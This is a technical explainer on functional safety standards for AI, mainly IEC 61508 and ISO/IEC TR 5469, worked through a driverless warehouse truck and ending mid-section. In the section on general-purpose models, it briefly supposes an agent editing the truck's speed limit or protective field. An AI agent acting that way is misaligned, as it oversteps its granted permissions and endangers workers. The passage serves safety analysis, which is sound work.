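# Functional safety standards for AI systems, and human and programmatic control

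## What functional safety is and which documents apply it to AI

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. For example, a sensor that halts a press when a hand comes near must act at the right moment. A fire-resistant wall or a thick tank wall falls outside the term because it protects people without having to act. The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and whose current edition dates from 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in any industry, and committees have based separate standards on it for process plants, railways, cars, nuclear power and machinery.

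IEC 61508 grew out of a dispute over a new technology. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, recalls that before the 1980s protective systems used simple relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was opaque, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that it was too easy to change and that there were no settled methods for developing it. The standard set out those methods. AI now faces much the same objections, with one important difference. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network ends up following, so a reviewer cannot check them line by line as they can a controller's program.

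ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published jointly, addresses that problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged.

### The basic terms, applied to a driverless truck

A hypothetical driverless warehouse truck travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 0.3 s to react. Its camera delivers 10 images a second, and a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples) checks each image for people. A person enters the truck's path twice an hour on average.

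These numbers determine how far ahead the truck must detect a person. It travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m before the brakes act and 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 m while braking, so it needs 2.6 m and 2.3 s to stop. At full speed it moves 20 cm between images.

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines the basic terms, and TR 5469 repeats the definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving truck carrying a load. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the truck driving on while a person stands in front of it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so some risk will remain even in a safe system.

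The equipment under control is the machine that poses the hazards, in this case the truck's chassis, motor and lifting gear. The standard treats the system that steers and drives the truck in normal work as separate from this equipment. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition in which the risk is tolerable. The truck's safety function is to detect a person in its path and stop, and its safe state is standing still. Because each function covers only one event, the truck needs another function to protect against tipping over in a bend.

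The scope of functional safety is less settled than these definitions suggest. The formal definition includes "other risk reduction measures" besides electronics, and TR 5469 interprets this as including non-technical measures. Lundteigen finds the definition too vague to work with. Her own covers only active systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology, and she classes alarm procedures and trained staff as organisational safety. The disagreement matters when a person is part of the protection. Under the broader reading, a worker whose task is to press the stop button can be part of a safety function, whereas under Lundteigen's definition the worker supplements it from outside.

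Failures are either random hardware failures or systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance damage to a component, and engineers describe it by a rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures, and only changing these removes it. If the truck's image sensor burns out, the failure is random, and replacing the sensor fixes it. If the network overlooks people crouching behind a pallet because the training images contained none, the failure is systematic. Replacing the computer would not help, because an identical network will overlook the same person in the same situation. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation of the draft TR 5469, also distinguish between fault, error and failure, which people tend to confuse. In the example of the crouching worker, the gap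 in the training data is the fault, the output "no person" is the error, and the truck not stopping is the failure.

When protective systems consisted of hardware alone, engineers worried mainly about random failures. Their attention shifted to systematic failures as these systems came to include software. Trained networks make systematic failures an even greater concern, because most faults in the network itself are already present when it is released.

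### The order of risk reduction

IEC 61508 ranks the ways of reducing a risk, with safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. This order makes sense for the truck. Halving its speed to 1 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 2.6 m to 0.8 m without relying on any component to work on demand. Marking out separate aisles for people also reduces the risk by design. The camera, network and brakes together form a protective device, so they belong to the second step. Warning signs and training belong to the third, and they depend on people reading and remembering them.

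TR 5469 covers AI only in the second of the three steps. An AI program that planned the warehouse so that trucks and people seldom met might prevent more injuries than any detector, but the document would give its developer no guidance.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades for how dependable a safety function must be, with SIL 4 the strictest. The grade applies to the whole function, for example from sensor to brake, so "a SIL 2 camera" strictly means a camera fit for use in a SIL 2 function.

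Each level corresponds to a band of permitted failure, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. Engineers call each occasion a demand. In low-demand mode, with less than one demand a year on average, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed. The measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour in high-demand mode, with one demand a year or more, and in continuous mode, in which the function runs as part of normal operation. Lundteigen gives both sets of bands, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the risk reduction that each low-demand band represents.

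| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

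The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. In Lundteigen's example, a function has a failure probability of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band, so it fails once in 200 demands. If the plant makes one demand a year, the accident that the function guards against happens once in 200 years instead of every year.

Each safety integrity level (SIL) permits a tenth of the failures permitted by the level below it. Higher levels also require more work that failure rates don't measure, because IEC 61508 recommends different techniques for each level. For instance, it makes no recommendation about systematically checking for error-prone features of the programming language at SIL 1 or SIL 2, but highly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions comply with it.

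The truck faces two demands an hour, which puts it far into high-demand mode. Its target is fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. A million hours is 114 years of continuous running for one truck, but a fleet of a hundred trucks reaches that total in under 14 months. Over those million hours, two million people will have entered a truck's path and the networks will have checked 36 billion images. The example assigns the whole allowed failure rate to the network, but in a real truck the brakes, wiring and computer would account for part of it.

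Setting such a target for a neural network is problematic because failure rates were made for components that wear out. As Lundteigen notes, the calculated figures leave out some types of failure and are subject to the uncertainty of the data and models behind them, which is one reason the standard has levels and does not rely on numbers alone. For systematic failures, it relies on prescribed techniques. If those techniques do not suit a trained network, the target has to cover systematic failures as well, which the standard never used it to do.

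### What ISO 3691-4 requires of such trucks

*AI at work* (2021) describes three layers of machinery standards: basic standards (type A), standards for a group of machines or devices (type B), and standards for one kind of machine (type C). ISO 3691-4, the type C standard for driverless industrial trucks, expresses dependability in the performance levels of ISO 13849, a type B standard. These levels run from a to e, with e the strictest.

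TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports that the 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions and requires at least level d for detecting people and controlling the brakes. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, treats SIL 3 and level e as alternatives for the same hazard. SIL 2 and level d are each one grade lower, which makes them natural counterparts, so the truck's target is about what ISO 3691-4 requires. A developer should still confirm the pairing in ISO 13849 before relying on it.

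An older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detector generate a signal the brakes could use to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person. An assessor therefore has to judge detection and braking together, because a truck with worn brakes may not stop in time even if its detection network had excellent test results.

The 2020 edition is also limited to stationary people. TÜV Rheinland points out that its scope excludes people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path, as they do in the example. If someone steps out 2 m ahead, the truck is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reaches them, even if the network detects them in the first image. A better network would not help. The remedy is a lower speed or separate aisles, which belong to the first step of risk reduction. The target of one failure in a million hours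 can sensibly count only those people for whom the truck had room to stop.

The standard uses speed in this way. If the operator mutes the detection of people and there is more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, the truck may travel at no more than 0.3 m/s. At that speed, a truck with the brakes and reaction time in the example would stop within 14 cm.

These figures come from ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2020), which is no longer current. The final draft of its successor, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), still has clauses on detecting people in the truck's path and on testing that detection. Designers should now take the required levels from the new edition.

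### Why machine learning fits badly

IEC 61508 advises against one use of AI but does not ban it, although the standard is often said to forbid AI, and Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit it. The claim comes from row 5 of Table A.2 in IEC 61508-3, the part on software. That row covers "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means AI that predicts or corrects faults in a system. *AI at work* reports that the standard is neutral on this technique at SIL 1. From SIL 2 upwards the technique is "not recommended", according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7 of the same standard, which says that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

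Read literally, row 5 does not apply to the truck's network, because the network detects people and does not correct faults. This gives the developer little reassurance, since the reasons for the entry also apply to the network. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that AI may make it harder to achieve correctness against the specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour, and a design that others can verify and test.

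The first of these is the most fundamental. Conventional development starts from a written specification, and every later check compares the product with it. A trained network gets its behaviour from data. The instruction "Detect every person in the path" does not settle whether someone in a wheelchair, or half hidden by a carton, is covered. The training images determine that, perhaps without anyone noticing how. TR 5469 uses pedestrians in wheelchairs to make this point. As a counter-example, it cites existing sensor standards that break person detection down into measurable parts, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a tolerance, regardless of the software used. A partial specification is therefore possible, though it covers what the sensor must resolve better than what a person can look like.

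*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) traces the advice against AI to dynamic reconfiguration, meaning software that alters itself during operation. This is a strong argument against a truck that keeps learning in the warehouse, because its behaviour drifts from what the testers examined, but it doesn't apply to a network that the developer freezes after training. The paper's other argument applies to frozen networks too, because they generalise from a finite set of examples, while the rules for safety software assume that somebody worked out the required behaviour beforehand.

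The misfit also varies by technique. An annex to TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and lists most techniques as applicable to AI, including error-detecting codes, interface testing, version control and stress testing. The main difficulties are with the trained model. Coding standards are very hard to apply to it, formal proof hardly works for a whole AI system, and testers can struggle to cover the range of possible inputs. Engineers can still apply the old procedures to the ordinary code that runs the model, such as the libraries that do its arithmetic. The annex doesn't assess fault correction and lists that entry only as under review for future editions.

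According to TR 5469, some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists IEC 60880 for nuclear plants and DO-178C for aircraft software among those that exclude it at high integrity levels. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is a poor basis for approving AI because, according to the same paper, it allows AI only in the sense that it never mentions it.

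*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that finding a safety integrity level (SIL) and then applying the measures listed for it can hardly work for machine learning. It argues that developers should instead show, case by case, why the measures they chose are sufficient. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise finds a gap between AI methods and those that safety standards recommend, and expects alternative safety arguments to close it. Engineers call such an argument, backed by evidence for a stated use, a safety case. It gives the developer more freedom but leaves the assessor without a checklist, so much depends on the assessor's competence.

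### Kinds of document, and the place of TR 5469

The letters in a document's number show what a developer can do with it. People regularly overlook them.

| Kind | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements, after a full vote of the national standards bodies | IEC 61508; ISO 3691-4 |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements on a subject still in development, or without the agreement that a standard needs | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of AI systems |
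| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Requirements issued quickly to meet an urgent need, after a narrower agreement | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles |
| Technical report (TR) | Information only | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |

Nobody can comply with a technical report, because it contains no requirements. A purchasing contract therefore cannot meaningfully require "conformity with TR 5469", and a certificate of conformity would be worth very little. The document's status is easy to mistake. Lundteigen calls TR 5469 a technical specification in passing, and the Indian edition has "Indian Standard" on its cover although the text is identical. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also an identical adoption, keeps the label "Technical Report".

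iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024) gives 8 January 2024 as the release date of TR 5469 and 73 pages as its length. The stated purpose is to help developers of safety-related systems apply AI appropriately, by making them aware of its properties, its risks and the methods available. The scope takes in three uses of AI, and one truck could contain all of them. The network that detects people is AI inside a safety function. If a second AI system steered the truck and a conventional laser scanner stopped it, a non-AI safety function would be protecting people from AI-controlled equipment. And if the manufacturer used an AI tool to write the scanner's software, that would be AI in the development of a safety function.

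TR 5469 first defines its terms and gives an overview of functional safety. Clause 6 then classifies applications by usage level (how directly the AI affects a safety function) and technology class (how far known methods can verify it). Clause 7 divides an AI system into three stages (acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it and producing outputs) and has the developer set acceptance criteria for each. Clause 8 covers the properties that cause problems, including opacity, changing surroundings and deliberate attack. The remaining clauses cover remedies, with verification and validation in Clause 9, protective architectures in Clause 10 and development processes in Clause 11.

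Four annexes follow, all informative like the rest of the document. Annex A is the row-by-row reading of IEC 61508-3, Annex B works through an automotive and a robotics example, Annex C adds detail on testing and data, and Annex D maps the AI life cycle in ISO/IEC 5338 to the life cycle in IEC 61508.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected early in 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the hardware part, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition remains current and row 5 is unchanged. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, has put online applies to AI in technology class I, which existing methods can verify. It applies to class II, where existing methods need additions, only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS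 22440. If that wording is approved, the requirements for the developer of the truck's network will depend on the network's class.

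## Classifying what the AI does and how well it can be verified

Clause 6 of TR 5469 grades an AI component by usage level and by technology class, then combines the two grades in a table. A designer can often alter the usage level by changing the truck's design, but this seldom makes a neural network easier to verify, so it makes sense to settle the usage level first.

### Usage levels

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes six levels.

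| Level | Where the AI is | What sets the level apart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | The AI can make the system function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety-related system | The AI cannot make those decisions; for example, it only runs diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development | The resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development | The resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
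| C | Outside the safety function | The AI can still affect the function indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function | The AI has no effect on the function, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

Level C includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that changes how often the safety function has to act. Its example for level D is a sandbox or a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into isolated parts.

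The letters do not rank the levels by danger. For example, if an offline tool at level B1 misconfigures a scanner, every truck in the fleet gets the same fault.

### Technology classes

AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards cover only part of the work, but the developer can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to Class III if the existing standards do not suffice and no known methods would achieve that reduction.

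Under TR 5469, engineers can treat a machine-learned model as Class I, rather than Class II or III, if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters after training. Suppose a program learns two coefficients that predict the truck's braking distance from its speed and load. An engineer can check both against physics and a few braking tests. Nobody can check the millions of parameters in a network that detects people this way.

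The class also depends on the task and on when the technology is assessed. A network might qualify for Class II if it only has to detect workers in reflective vests in well-lit aisles, but might be Class III if it has to detect anyone, in any clothing and any light. TR 5469 describes Class III in terms of the state of knowledge at the time of publication, so new methods could move an unchanged technology into Class II.

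### The table that crosses them

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts plus additional requirements suited to the level | No suitable set of properties and methods known | Before release only |
| D | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts | May continue during operation |

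The additional requirements for Class II come from Clauses 8 to 11.

The table allows the AI to keep learning during operation only at level D, because if nothing the AI does can affect the safety function, a change in its behaviour can't either. A later passage of TR 5469 is less strict and recommends only very careful consideration before using self-adapting systems at levels A to C. The table's rule is better to follow.

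### One component, several classes

A neural network runs on several layers of ordinary technology, and each layer can belong to a different class. Egawa and Mariani list the layers from top to bottom as the application and learning framework, the model and calculation libraries, and the machine code and hardware. The libraries that do the truck network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained model above them is probably Class II or III. A supplier therefore cannot justify advertising a detector as "Class I" on the basis of its libraries alone.

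The car industry divides the work similarly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 covers everything else, including the ordinary code that prepares a model's inputs and processes its outputs.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects to how TR 5469 divides AI into parts. The wording he quotes separates a model, which holds the knowledge, from an algorithm that queries it, and suggests that existing principles can often cover the algorithm. His counterexample is adaptive control, as in a NASA test aircraft whose neural network turned the pilot's inputs into engine commands and kept learning in flight. The network in that aircraft was itself the controller, so it makes little sense to treat it like a software library.

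The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces instead separates a model from its learned parameters, and applies existing principles only to the model's implementation. This answers much of the objection, because the controller's knowledge would count as learned parameters, which those principles don't cover. Ladkin's example still exposes a gap, because a controller that learns in flight affects safety too directly for level D, the only level at which the table allows learning. The designer would have to treat it as the equipment's ordinary control system and protect people with a separate safety function that does not learn.

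### Five designs of the truck

In the first design below, the network replaces the laser scanner. In the other four, a conventional scanner stops the truck and the AI does something else.

| Use of the AI | Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone commands the stop | A1 | The network meets the full target of the safety function |
| It diagnoses a dirty scanner | A2 | It finds enough of the dirty scanners |
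| It tunes the scanner offline | B1 | The resulting settings are safe |
| It slows the truck early | C | The scanner protects people even if the network fails |
| It plans routes behind a partition | D | No route and no software fault can impair the scanner's protection |

The first design requires by far the most work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a railway paper, reports that the usual accuracy target for AI models is 80–99% and that railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. If the truck's network detected 99% of the people in its path in time, it would miss one person every 50 hours. The target of one dangerous failure in a million hours is 20,000 times stricter. The network would also need a complete set of Class II requirements, and its developer would have to freeze it after training.

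Using the AI to diagnose dirt requires a much weaker claim about its reliability. If dirt blinded a scanner once in 100,000 hours, for example, and nothing else detected it, the AI would have to catch more than nine in ten dirty scanners to bring the rate of undetected blinding below one in a million hours. A developer can test this by deliberately dirtying scanners. TR 5469 notes that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change with the function's importance. If the scanner's built-in dirt check already meets the target, the AI contributes little to safety and needs less evidence. If the AI stops the truck without anyone confirming the diagnosis, A1 is the more cautious grade.

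Offline tuning may be the easiest way to use AI close to the safety function. The AI produces a short list of settings, which an engineer can read and test on the scanner like any others, so the Class I route is available. The engineer still has to look for side effects. For example, the tool might try to reduce false stops by requiring five scans in a row to detect an object instead of two. If each scan takes 0.04 s, the truck travels another 24 cm before it starts to brake. The tool also needs some assurance, and how much depends on how heavily the developer relies on its output.

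The fourth design has benefits, such as fewer sudden stops and fewer slipped loads, but it does not allow a less dependable scanner. Even if the network cut the demands from two an hour to one every five hours, a truck whose scanner had failed unnoticed would still meet a person before the end of a shift. At two an hour, a truck that runs continuously faces 17,520 demands a year. To reach low-demand mode, with less than one a year, the network would have to let through fewer than 6 in 100,000, which requires the reliability of a SIL 4 function.

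For the route planner in the fifth design to be level D, the developer has to partition it from the scanner's software and limit where and how fast it can send the truck. The partition keeps a crash in the planner from disturbing the scanner's software. Without the limits, the planner could still send the truck through the canteen aisle at lunchtime, which would raise the demand rate. That is an indirect effect, so the planner would be level C. The limits need their own evidence, but the planner may then keep learning.

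### How classification goes wrong

Developers have a strong incentive to call an output "advisory", because levels C and D require less evidence than A1. Suppose the network in the fourth design slows the truck to 1 m/s so reliably that an engineer shortens the scanner's protective field from 2.6 m to 0.8 m, the stopping distance at that speed. This eliminates the false stops, but if the network misses someone, the truck approaches at full speed, covers 0.6 m before the brakes act, and hits the person at about 1.9 m/s. Shortening the field made the network part of the safety function, so its level changed from C to A1 even though the network itself had not changed.

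Levels C and D can be hard to tell apart. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads while a ship takes on fuel. Operators see the forecast and can act early. If the concentration reaches the flammability limit anyway, an independent conventional system shuts the operation down. The paper assigns level D because the shutdown does not depend on the forecast. But the forecast is meant to avoid shutdowns, so it lowers the demand rate on the safety function, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C.

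Level C seems the better grade. At level D the existing standards suffice and the model may keep learning, whereas at level C the developer has to freeze it and, if it is Class II, meet additional requirements. Those requirements ought to address a weakness that Flehmig and colleagues report: the forecast severely underestimates leaks above 1 g/s, because the data contain few of them. When the system has to estimate the leak rate itself, its forecasts of hydrogen concentration are off by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and hydrogen can ignite at concentrations as low as 4%. The paper concludes that the system must remain advisory. It does so as long as nobody cites the forecast to justify testing the shutdown less often or leaving out another safeguard.

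Human supervision also makes classification harder. TR 5469 places systems that help a supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision at level C or D. But such a system is part of the protection if the safety case relies on the supervisor to prevent an accident and the supervisor acts only when the system advises it.

Incomplete separation is harder to spot than a shortened protective field. The planner and the scanner's software may share a processor, a power supply or a data line. If a heavy route calculation delays the stop signal by 0.2 s, the truck travels another 40 cm, and a test run while the planner is idle will not reveal the delay. In the hydrogen system, the forecast and the shutdown read the same sensors. A failed sensor affects both, so the forecast is no backup against that fault, although sharing sensors does not let the AI disturb the shutdown.

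The third common mistake is to claim Class II without methods to support it. Class III rules out every level except D, so a developer who wants to use a network will be tempted to claim Class II first and look for methods later. The definition requires the developer to first name a method and an acceptance criterion for each safety property, and to explain why meeting the criterion reduces the risk enough. The alternative safety arguments that IET expects developers to make would have to include this explanation. Testing the network on 10,000 images is not enough without a reason to believe that those images represent the warehouse. Without such a reason, the correct grade is Class III.

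### What the scheme leaves open

TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example, so a company may use a different one. The scheme is also less detailed than it looks, because the rows for A1, A2, B1, B2 and C in the original table have identical entries. A Class II network that stops the truck and one that only slows it early both need an "appropriate set of requirements", but the table does not indicate how much smaller the second set can be. The SAFEXPLAIN project aims to fill some of this gap. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, it is devising increasingly complex protective designs for different usage levels of deep learning.

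The scheme does not assign a safety integrity level (SIL) either. A network at level A1 and Class II falls into the same cell whether its function has to meet SIL 1 or SIL 3. The developer therefore has to derive the SIL from the hazards, as with any other safety function, and then judge whether the methods for Class II are strong enough for it. TR 5469 calls factors such as transparency, the complexity of the surroundings and the maturity of the technology highly relevant to classification. It gives no rule for weighing them, so two competent assessors could easily classify the same system differently.

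The scheme is most useful while a team can still choose between designs, because it shows that moving the network from A1 to C saves more work than any improvement in training is likely to. It is much less useful as a label on a finished product. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders treat even informative standards documents as evidence of good practice, so a careless grade could still cause trouble after an accident.

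### Where general-purpose models and agents fall

Under Clause 6, the usage level of a large language model depends on what it does, as with any other AI. A model that interprets camera images and commands the stop is at level A1, one that writes the scanner's software is at B1, and one that summarises shift reports, with no connection to the truck, is at D. According to BSI, the planned successor, TS 22440, will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise.

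The class is harder to determine. Nobody can analyse the parameters of a large model well enough for Class I. For Class II, the developer needs to define the required properties and have methods to verify them. Both are difficult for a model that accepts any text or image and can produce almost any answer. At every level except D, the rule on learning also requires the developer to show that the model has not changed since it was tested. The developer may be unable to show this if an outside company runs the model.

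Recent work on evaluating these models does not close the gap. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to assess language models, multimodal models and agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools). They leave out robots and real-time control because the available evaluation methods are not mature enough. They also note that a model's score can depend on whether testers read its internal probabilities or its written answers, and that some providers reveal only part of those probabilities.

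Under their thresholds, an agent gets the lowest safety rating if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a safety function in low-demand mode to fail on fewer than 10% of demands. The two percentages measure different things, but an agent could stay well below the 20% threshold and still be far too unreliable to stop a truck safely.

Agents also make level D harder to justify. An agent that can edit the truck's settings could raise the speed limit or shrink the scanner's protective field without breaching any partition, so the separation has to cover its permissions as well as its software. Many agents also store notes and consult them later, so their behaviour can change even though the model's parameters stay fixed. The table does not make clear whether this counts as learning, but a cautious assessor would assume it does.

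For now, a general-purpose model used as supplied is best treated as Class III, which leaves only level D. A developer has a better case for Class II after training a large vision model further on a narrow task, freezing it and restricting its output to "person" or "no person". The argument is then similar to the one for the truck's own network and requires the same evidence.

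## Turning hazards into requirements on data and model

The evidence for a Class II network consists mainly of acceptance criteria and proof that the network meets them. An acceptance criterion is a stated result that a component must reach to be accepted as safe enough. To derive these criteria, Clause 7 of TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages. Data acquisition supplies the images for training and operation. Knowledge induction turns the training images and the engineers' knowledge into a network. Processing turns each new camera image into an output such as "person".

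TR 5469 calls this the three-stage realization principle. Its main purpose is to make engineers examine the data as well as the software. The principle does not replace the IEC 61508 safety life cycle.

### From a property to an acceptance criterion

For each stage, the developer lists the desirable properties, breaks each one down into topics and chooses methods for each topic. The acceptance criteria follow from the methods. The developer then has to show, in an overall argument, that these criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk, for example that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

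Annex B applies this chain to a machine much like the truck, a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away everything in the image is. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. The annex grades the network as A1 and Class II and lists six properties for it, including verifiability, which it works through for the processing stage. The last column below adds what the developer of the example truck might specify.

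| Topic | Criteria in Annex B | Possible entry for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| How to assess the network's performance | Performance indicators for pixels, images, image sequences and the whole data set | Share of people whom the network misses until it is too late to stop |
| How the results relate to existing safety standards | Documents that trace the requirements | Link to the level that ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people |
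| Whether the tests would reveal failures caused by a combination of factors | Test plans, independent review, statistical analysis, qualified tools, process failure analysis | List of the combinations of lighting, posture and so on to test |
| When verification is complete | Test plans, stopping criteria set in advance, process failure analysis | Number of images per combination, fixed before testing starts |

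The criteria in the annex are mostly types of evidence. The annex sets no threshold for any performance indicator, so a developer who copied its table would still have to supply every number. It states that the developer can analyse the other properties in the same way, but does not analyse them itself.

The platform also has an easier task than the truck. An engineer can check an estimated distance with a laser, and the platform stops for any object that is too close. The truck's network has to recognise people, so its developer must first decide what counts as a correct output for an arm sticking out from behind a shelf.

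### Deriving the number

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, has a similar gap. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it derives safety requirements for AI from sources that include the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of the system's possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered in operation. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets such as error rates.

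Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives model requirements from a hazard for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. He starts from a limit of one lost warning in 1,000 flight hours. Based on an analysis of the possible causes, he allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the AI component misses. He halves this because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average. He then uses the result to derive how many images in a series of 12 must show the sign before the system confirms it, and how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

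Pai also explains how a frozen network can have a failure probability even though its mistakes are systematic. The probability comes from how often the images it gets wrong occur in operation. A test result therefore applies only where those images are about as common as they were in the test.

The same approach works for the truck. A limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, with two demands an hour, allows the network to miss one person in two million. Suppose people become visible 4.6 m ahead. The truck needs 2.6 m to stop, so the network has one second, or ten images, to detect them. If one detection is enough to stop the truck and misses in different images are independent, the network can miss the person in up to about 23% of images. If the developer requires three detections to avoid false stops, the limit is about 10%.

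Both limits depend heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next, which is implausible here. Ten images taken within a second are nearly identical, and a network that overlooks someone behind a pallet in the first will probably overlook them in the tenth. If the misses always occurred together, the limit per image would be one in two million. The developer should therefore set the criterion for whole sequences and measure how often the network misses a person in all ten images.

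### Why the usual checks fall short

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 explains why established verification methods work poorly for trained networks. Without a written specification, a tester who finds that the network ignores crouching people cannot trace the fault to an individual requirement. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that test data contain hidden assumptions about where the system may operate. A developer who takes all the test images during the day shift implicitly assumes that the truck never works at night.

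In conventional safety software, each hazard usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test separately. This is not possible with a neural network. If the developer adds 2,000 images of crouching people, training changes parameters that the network also uses to detect everyone else, and it may start to miss people in wheelchairs. The developer therefore has to repeat all the tests after each such change. Ullrich and colleagues similarly conclude that if a developer buys a general model and trains it further for a specific task, the extra training invalidates any earlier proof of safety.

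Test coverage is also less informative for neural networks than for conventional programs. A conventional program's structure roughly matches the structure of its task, so testing every branch of the code exercises every rule. In a typical image network, a single image can run nearly all the code, so engineers can easily reach full code coverage and learn almost nothing about which people the network detects.

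Finally, the warehouse can change after release so that the data no longer represents it, for example when the operator installs new lamps. Even thorough tests then become outdated.

Understanding the trained network would solve most of these problems, but TR 5469 considers this the harder approach. It concentrates instead on how the developer built the network, and especially on the data.

### Four questions about the data

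In the hazard analysis, the team first asks what could make the truck's network fail to detect a person, and turns each cause into an attribute of the data, such as lighting or posture. It also defines the limits of operation, such as indoor aisles only. Under Clause 9.3.3, the developer then answers four questions.

| Question | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Scenario coverage: are there data for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis? | Do any images show people crouching behind pallets? |
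| Variation: do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk? | Do crouching people appear in every kind of lighting and clothing? |
| Quantity and diversity: are there enough data for each situation, and do they differ enough? | Do 200 images show many different people, or one colleague 200 times? |
| Stability: do the results hold when the input changes in ways that a human would consider irrelevant? | Does the network still detect the same person if the image is slightly brighter? |

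The amount of data for the third question depends on the failure rate that the developer wants to claim and the confidence required, and it should be traceable. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) works through an example in which the requirement is 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers first check that the requirement is unambiguous and follows from a requirement on the AI system, and that 10,000 images adequately represent the intended surroundings. They then test boundary cases and use a simulator to add hazardous shadows that the real images lack.

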